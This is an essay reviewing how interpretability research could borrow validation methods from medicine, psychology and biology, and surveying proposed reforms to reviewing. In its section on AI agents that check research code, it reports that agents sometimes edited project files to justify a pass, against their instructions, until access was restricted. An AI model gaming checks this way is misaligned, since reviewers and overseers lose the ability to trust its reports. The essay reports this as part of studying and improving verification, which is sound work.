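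When no perfect test was available to check a new diagnostic test, an early approach was to compare it with an imperfect one and give a further test only to patients whose results disagreed. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a 2019 review, notes that experts typically advise against this because it biases the estimates of accuracy. If both tests miss an infection, their results agree, so the patient never gets the further test that could reveal the error.

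Latent-class analysis estimates the error rates of several tests without treating any of them as perfect. It assumes that each patient belongs to one of two hidden classes, infected or not, and finds the error rates that best explain the tests' combined results. Whether this can work depends partly on having at least as many independent observations as unknowns. Two tests have four possible pairs of results, but the shares of patients with each pair must add up to 1, so they provide only three independent observations. There are five unknowns: the share of infected patients and each test's sensitivity and specificity.

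The invented results below, for 1,000 patients, fit two very different accounts.

| Account | Infected | First test is right | Second test is right | Both positive | Only first positive | Only second positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tests are equally good | 500 | 80% | 80% | 340 | 160 | 160 | 340 |
| The first test is perfect | 500 | 100% | 68% | 340 | 160 | 160 | 340 |

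More patients would not help, because both accounts predict the same results. A third test would distinguish them. Suppose it agrees with the first test as often as the second does. If all three tests are 80% accurate, the second and third will agree on 68% of patients, but if the first is perfect, they will agree on only 56%. In general, three tests provide seven independent observations for seven unknowns. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* mentions a "rule of three" for this reason.

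The count works only if the tests' errors are independent. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that they often aren't, because tests may measure the same substance or all work better on severe cases. Adding one unknown for a shared error brings the total to eight, too many for three tests to estimate. Keddie and colleagues found that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, while allowing for shared errors reduced precision only slightly. They recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure whether any exist.

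Researchers don't always agree on when tests are independent. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* evaluates four tests for sheep and goats, and allows for shared errors between two antibody tests because they measure the same biological process. *Diagnostic accuracy of three tests for Salmonella Typhi infection in adult patients* treats three typhoid tests as independent because they have different targets. But two of them detect antibodies, so both might miss a patient who has produced few. With only three tests in one population, researchers can't detect this problem from the results alone.

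Someone could apply the same analysis to GPT-2 small by having three methods each classify its 144 attention heads as name movers or not, then estimating each method's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. But interpretability methods probably share even more errors than medical tests do, since they often use the same activations on the same sentences. The analysis also assumes that every head either is or isn't a name mover. That kind of assumption usually holds for infection, but a head may copy names in some sentences and do something else in others.

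### Measuring a trait nobody can see

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, also lacks a gold standard. *Toward an operative diagnosis in sepsis* borrows from psychology, where researchers have long had to measure things that nobody can observe, such as intelligence, fear and trust. Psychologists call these things constructs. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

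*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explains how to argue that a test measures something that can't be observed directly, which it calls a construct. The researcher states a theory of how the construct relates to things people can observe, then checks the theory's predictions. If a test measures anxiety, for example, scores should rise before an exam. When a prediction fails, the problem may be the test, the theory, or the experiment. Interpretability researchers have the same difficulty when no method can find a "carry the one" variable in a language model, because the methods may be inadequate or the variable may not exist.

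Campbell and Fiske added a stricter requirement in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959). Scores for the same trait measured by different methods should correlate, and they should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits measured by the same method. One reason for concern was that early tests of social intelligence may have measured little besides ordinary intelligence, since their scores correlated so strongly with scores on ordinary intelligence tests.

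Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 prompts for harmful intent and for rudeness, using a probe and an SAE feature for each. The correlations below are invented.

| Measures compared | If the tools work | If they mostly reflect the method |
|---|---|---|
| Harm probe and harm feature | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Rudeness probe and rudeness feature | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Harm probe and rudeness probe | 0.20 | 0.60 |
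| Harm feature and rudeness feature | 0.25 | 0.65 |

A paper that reported only the 0.35 could present it as modest support for the harm probe. The 0.60 shows that the harm probe has more in common with a probe for a different concept, perhaps because both respond to prompt length. Reviewers could easily ask for this check, because it requires only a second concept and a second method. The check would have been useful for many concept detectors that researchers have compared on accuracy alone.

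Two tools can agree on which prompts are harmful even if the network never uses that information. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) warns against assigning an attention head a meaningful role until a matched intervention has tested that role. This applies even if the head is important to the model's behaviour, carries information that a probe can decode, and passes a test in which researchers reverse its removal. Psychologists can seldom run such an intervention, because they can't set someone's anxiety to an exact value and leave everything else unchanged.

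### Growing a family tree in the laboratory

Evolutionary biologists work out how species are related by comparing their genes or bodies, but nobody recorded the lineages as they split. In 1978 Felsenstein proved that when some lineages evolve much faster than others, parsimony, a popular method that chooses the tree with the fewest changes, can become more likely to choose the wrong tree as more data are added. Biologists often test methods on simulated evolution, where they know the true tree, but a simulation includes only the processes its programmer thought of.

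*Experimental Phylogenetics* (Hillis, Bull and colleagues, 1992) tested five methods of reconstructing evolutionary trees on a real lineage whose history was known. The researchers bred a virus that infects bacteria, used a chemical to speed up its mutations, and split the population at recorded points. They then mapped the DNA of the final viruses and used each method to reconstruct the tree from the maps. All five methods produced the correct branching order, which was unlikely to be luck because even eight lineages can branch in 135,135 ways. The methods differed on how much change had happened along each branch. The researchers also used one method to reconstruct the ancestors' DNA maps, and more than 98% of the reconstruction matched the ancestral viruses they had kept.

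Success on one known tree didn't guarantee success on others. In *Exceptional Convergent Evolution in a Virus* (1997), Bull, Badgett and colleagues, including Hillis, adapted separate lines of another virus to high temperatures. Many of the same mutations appeared independently in different lines. Reconstruction from the complete genomes produced the wrong tree, and the true tree fit the data significantly worse. The field needed both experiments, the first to show that the methods could work on real organisms and the second to show a condition under which they fail.

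Interpretability researchers already test methods on networks with planted mechanisms, and AuditBench similarly plants behaviours in different ways. Their task is harder than that of Hillis and colleagues, who wanted to know about ancestry. Hillis and colleagues could control when the lineages split and leave the mutations to chance, so they knew the true answer while keeping the process fairly natural. Controlling a network's training history doesn't reveal its mechanism, so researchers have to plant one, which makes the test somewhat less realistic.

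The experiment would apply better to questions about a network's history. Researchers could train copies of a model on different data at recorded points, then test whether a method can identify which copies share a stage of training. This test would suit tools said to trace a behaviour to its training data.

### What complete access changes

| Field | What nobody can check directly | What the field came to expect | Failure behind it | Does it suit neural networks? |
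|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience | Which parts of the brain do a job, and how | Correction for the number of tests | Uncorrected tests found activity in a dead salmon | Yes, for large searches, but researchers also need random networks as controls |
| Topic modelling | Which topics are correct | Evidence of coherence, from people at first and later from automatic scores | Models that predicted text better had less coherent topics | Yes, for claims that people understand a feature, but not for faithfulness |
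| Medical diagnosis | Who is really infected | Several imperfect tests, with allowance for shared errors | Treating an imperfect test as perfect gave biased results | Only partly, because methods share many errors and roles may not be yes-or-no |
| Psychology | The trait itself | Agreement between methods, and separation from other traits | Tests of social intelligence resembled ordinary intelligence tests | Yes, for concept detectors, along with interventions |
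| Evolutionary biology | How lineages split in the past | Tests of methods on simulated or laboratory-grown trees | A popular method could grow more certain of a wrong tree | Yes, though it is harder to plant a mechanism than to control ancestry |

Most of these practices make up for something researchers can't do. A neuroscientist can record only some of a brain's neurons and can't make a copy of the brain with scrambled connections to use as a control. A biologist can't rerun the evolution of mammals. But someone with a network's weights can read every activation, repeat a run exactly, and change any component and undo the change. They can also randomise the weights while keeping the architecture, which provides a control, or train the network again from a different starting point.

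Researchers who have the weights are therefore rarely held back by a lack of access. But access isn't enough. Jonas and Kording also had complete access to their microprocessor, but they lacked a good idea of what to look for and a way to tell a useful description from a true but superficial one.

Reviewers can consider this difference when deciding which experiments to request. A brain-imaging team may have a good reason for scanning only 30 people, and a reviewer might accept a weaker test as the best available. A team that studies GPT-2 can usually add a random network, a second dataset or another combination of deleted heads with some extra computing time. Outsiders who study a closed model such as Claude face limits on what they can test that are closer to the brain-imaging team's, though the company that trained the model does not.

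## Which changes to reviewing have been proposed, and what is known of their effects?

The official guidelines have no criteria specific to interpretability, so a reviewer who asks for a random network as a control is relying on personal judgement. Several researchers want firmer rules. Their proposals would take effect while authors write a paper, while reviewers check it, or after it is published. Two of the proposals include counts of how common the problem is, and one includes a test of the remedy.

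### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to write down the assumptions behind their causal claims. For example, suppose researchers delete a neuron that seems to detect dogs, and the classifier starts to get dogs wrong. To conclude that the classifier uses this neuron to recognise dogs, they must assume, among other things, that the deletion didn't simply disrupt the layers that come after the neuron.

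Lin and Liu propose that a paper's abstract state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, which strategy supports it. A numbered section in the main text would list the assumptions and the reasons for believing each one. For every core assumption, the authors would test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it. Economists already work this way when they make causal claims. Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add these requirements to their submission checklists.

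Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show why stating assumptions could matter. Claiming that an SAE feature causes a behaviour assumes that the SAE found the model's own units, not one of many ways to divide up its activations. Lin and Liu cite later work in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. If earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers could have seen at once which conclusions this result cast doubt on.

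Lin and Liu audited ten papers to show that authors rarely do this. They chose the papers to cover four kinds of method, not at random, and one person did all the coding. No paper had a section on assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true, and three more partly did so. The other two distinguished the score from the causal claim, and both were critiques of existing methods.

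The audit seems too harsh on at least one paper. It lists no test that could have falsified the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, but Wang and colleagues did test whether the circuit was complete, which is one of the assumptions on Lin and Liu's list, and reported that it failed. Lin and Liu also fault the paper for not engaging with a concern that other researchers raised a year later, by Lin and Liu's own account. The audit is better evidence that authors don't label their assumptions than that they don't test them.

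Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, and again found no section on assumptions. This adds almost no evidence, because the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, not the main text where such a section would appear. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

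The most serious objection is that authors will paste in a standard paragraph and reviewers will accept it without scrutiny. Lin and Liu reply that reviewers should get guidance on telling real assumptions from perfunctory ones. But they also provide templates for authors to copy into their methods sections, which makes a standard paragraph easier to produce. The new section would also leave less space for experiments. Authors could escape the requirement by avoiding causal language, which would be an improvement only if their claims also became narrower. None of the three conferences includes the requirement in its 2026 reviewing guidelines.

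### Matching the words to the experiment

A less demanding reform would change only how authors describe their experiments. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal evidence. Their main example is a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
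|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal can be decoded from this layer |
| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer affects refusal on the prompts tested |
| Counterfactual | Would the model have refused this particular prompt if its activations had been different? | The change would have caused a refusal on this prompt |

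Evidence from one level doesn't justify a claim at a higher one. For instance, a probe that predicts refusal doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe found.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them. Language models classified the claims and methods, and people checked part of this work. About 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supported, or 47% if the researchers excused conventional phrases. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating these figures as a measure of how many findings are unreliable. Many researchers write that a model "encodes" something when they mean only that a probe can decode it.

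The figures also depend on debatable coding rules. The coders gave the same level to claims that a layer "may encode" a concept and claims that it does. More importantly, they put "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" at the counterfactual level, one level above activation patching. Most mismatches were by one level, and typically involved a patching experiment described in these words.

These two levels are less distinct for neural networks than in medicine, because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, while a doctor has to infer how the same patient would have done without the drug. Joshi and colleagues maintain that counterfactual claims need a further model of how the variables interact. That is reasonable for a claim about a concept like honesty, but it seems unnecessary for a claim about one activation and one output. Patching doesn't show whether another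 circuit could do the same job, but that is a problem of uniqueness, and calling it a counterfactual obscures this. The clearest overstatements are the 12.4% of claims with a gap of two levels, such as a probe result reported as what the model represents.

This reform would require little more than some editing, and reviewers sometimes insist on it already, as they did with the indirect-object paper. Joshi and colleagues argue that the wording matters because a method that works on the tested prompts may fail on others, and knowing exactly what an experiment established helps to predict when. They concede that nobody has yet tested such predictions in advance.

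*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* asks that interpretations be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Its example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and chooses the masculine form. Suppose a neuron is active whenever this happens, and every doctor in the examples is a man. The neuron may respond to doctors, which would suggest bias, or just to men, which wouldn't. To be falsifiable, the claim of bias must imply something that could turn out wrong, such as that the neuron stays inactive for men who aren't doctors. To be reproducible, it must hold on sentences unlike the original ones. To be predictive, it should identify inputs the model will fail on before anyone has seen it fail on them.

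Few people would object to these aims, but the paper says that many current mechanistic explanations fall short of them. A conference that enforced the standard strictly might have to reject much of the field's work, including the exploratory work that Olah and Jermyn defend. The case for the standard consists of arguments and examples, and does not include a trial in reviewing.

### Having AI agents run the code

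A carefully worded paper can still misdescribe its code, and reviewers seldom have time to compare the two. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI agents to do this. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and answers up to 23 yes-or-no questions about each project.

1. The system receives the research plan, code, data, a walkthrough of the code and the final report. For projects by human researchers, Bai and colleagues extract the plan from the paper.
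2. Agents check whether the code follows the plan, whether the results support the conclusions, and whether the report gives error bars or similar measures.
3. Another agent runs the code and looks for mistakes in it.
4. An agent repeats the experiment without seeing the report. A separate agent then checks whether the new results are within 5% of the old ones.
5. Finally, an agent tests whether the finding holds for a new model or new data, with up to three attempts to find a suitable case.

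Bai and colleagues tried this on 30 mechanistic interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 published by human researchers. Three of the paper's authors answered the same questions by hand, with one person per project.

Some of the errors the system found would be hard to detect from a report alone. One AI-written report gave a correlation of 0.66, but the repeated experiment gave 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, which the report didn't mention. Other errors were visible in the results. In an attempt to replicate the indirect-object circuit, an agent concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, although its circuit had scored −4.2% of the model's normal performance.

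The system caught 67 (77%) of the 87 failures that the human judges found, and reported 51 additional failures that the judges hadn't. These counts are approximate, since the paper's breakdown by category implies 68 additional failures. In one of the failures the system missed, a report presented a neuron's effect on a translation task as its average effect over all tasks.

It is unclear how many of the additional failures were real. The judges rated the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5, but they were rating their own system and looked at only one of its three runs. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate. Some disagreements were about taste, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. The scoring rule also inflated the number of failures, because a project failed a question if any of the three runs failed it. If each run wrongly failed 5% of sound answers, independently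 of the others, about 14% would fail at least once. When Bai and colleagues used a majority vote instead, overall agreement with the judges was 89.4%.

They also tested restricted versions of the system. The table shows how often each version agreed with the human judges.

| What the system could do | Coherence of the report | Reproducibility | Generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything and run the code | 89.3% | 80.6% | 81.1% |
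| Read everything but run nothing | – | 57.2% | 20.0% |
| Read only the report | 84.7% | 26.4% | 24.4% |

Running code made little difference to judgements of coherence. It seems to have helped a lot with the other two, but the restricted versions tended to mark as failed anything they couldn't check, which partly explains their low scores. The 81.1% for generalisation is also less impressive than it looks, because the judges and the system together reported only about seven failures of this kind and agreed on one.

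The system could save considerable time. It took about one hour to check a human-written project, while the judges took 3.35 hours on average. A reviewer with six such papers would need 20 extra hours to check them by hand. But someone would still have to verify the problems the system reported, and authors would have to prepare their code and data before submission. The agents also need supervision, because in early runs they sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, against their instructions. Bai and colleagues then restricted access to the files and monitored changes.

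A misleading explanation can still be reproducible, as with the crisp outlines from guided backpropagation. None of the 23 questions requires a test on a network with random weights or a search for rival explanations, so a paper could pass them all and still misdescribe the neuron it studies. Reviewers could add questions about both, and agents that can run code would be well suited to answering them.

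Bai and colleagues tested the system on finished projects rather than live conference submissions. They measured how well it agreed with people, so their study doesn't show whether the system's reports would lead reviewers to better decisions.

### Correcting the record

Some problems come to light only after publication. Variengien's later, less favourable test of the indirect-object circuit appeared in a forum comment, so someone who reads only the conference paper won't see it. Lan and colleagues cite the comment as an example of useful knowledge scattered across forums, chat servers and social media.

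One proposal is a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed attempts, and even objections to a single plot at any time. The community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and keep revising those guidelines. Software would record which assumptions each claim depends on and warn people who follow a claim when one of its assumptions fails.

Lan and colleagues cite standards from other fields as precedents. MIAME, from 2001, lists what biologists must report about a microarray experiment, which measures the activity of many genes at once. GRADE is a framework for rating how certain medical evidence is. The comparison is fair in that both standards help readers assess evidence, but neither shows which of two explanations is right when both fit the evidence equally well. Lan and colleagues don't measure how much either standard improved its field.

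Lan and colleagues argue that it is not too early for standards, because general methods such as activation patching have lasted, the guidelines would stay open to revision, and the literature will be harder to organise later. But one of their examples shows how a standard could be too rigid. They imagine auditors who reject a study of a model that detects signs of a heart attack because the study measured the probability of the answer "urgent" instead of a logit difference. As a reviewer of the indirect-object paper had pointed out, a logit difference captures only a preference between two answers. Which measure is appropriate depends on what the paper claims, so a guideline that favoured one everywhere would be wrong for some papers.

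The platform would also need a lot of unpaid work, and Distill's editors burned out on a much smaller project. Lan and colleagues hope public profiles will give reviewers credit for what they contribute. They had not yet recruited users or run a trial when they proposed the platform.

In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) propose that conferences review critiques of existing papers in a separate track. Their argument concerns machine learning in general. They say the large conferences can't make authors withdraw a flawed paper and have no procedure for attaching a correction to it, so critics turn to social media, where the outcome may depend on who has more followers. Reviewers for the new track would judge whether a critique was correct, substantive, constructive and significant. The criticised authors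 could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. NeurIPS set a precedent when it created a track for datasets and benchmarks, partly because its usual criteria suited them badly.

Critics can already submit to the main track, but Schaeffer and colleagues think reviewers there are often indifferent. ROAR had a similar problem when a reviewer counted its negative results against it. A researcher whose group had a critical paper on generative models rejected from ICML says one reviewer refused to raise the score because the paper offered no way to overcome the problem it described. The researcher adds that all of the group's critical papers meet this objection. This is one side's account, with only short extracts from the reviews, and the rejected paper wasn't about interpretability. The ICML editor had also written that a solution was "not necessary for acceptance"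 and asked for a more thorough investigation. So the account shows that some reviewers expect critics to supply a remedy, but we can't tell from it how often this decides the outcome.

A new track might attract petty or hostile submissions, and it would need more reviewers. The refutations could also be wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues mention one whose authors first reported that a defence against adversarial attacks had failed, then found errors in their own experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest more rounds of discussion with the original authors, which would protect good papers but take even more time.

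Interpretability would be difficult for such a track, because there may be no ground truth for checking a refutation either. The critique of saliency maps that NeurIPS accepted in 2018 drew a reply about confounded tasks three years later, and both papers made valid points. Reviewers could more easily judge a critique showing that a method gives the same result on a random network, since anyone can repeat that experiment.

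The NeurIPS rules for negative results and stress tests already include parts of the proposal to attach corrections to earlier papers. TMLR invites reproducibility studies and gives some of them a certificate. These policies give critics somewhere to publish, but they don't amount to a system for attaching corrections.

### How a conference could measure the effects

Lin and Liu, and Joshi and colleagues, counted faults in existing papers. Their counts can show that a problem exists, but not that their proposed remedies would fix it. A conference could test this by requiring a random half of its interpretability submissions to include a section on assumptions. Judges who didn't know the trial's purpose would then compare each paper's claims with its evidence.

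If half of the papers currently overstate their findings and the requirement would reduce this to 35%, the conference would need about 170 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. ACL 2023 received 189 direct submissions to its interpretability track, so a conference with a track that size would have to run the trial for two years or share it with another venue.

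If the judges scored only the wording of the claims, the reform could appear to succeed just because papers included a standard paragraph and some cautious verbs. Someone would also need to repeat a sample of the experiments from both groups, with random networks and new data, to see which findings held up.
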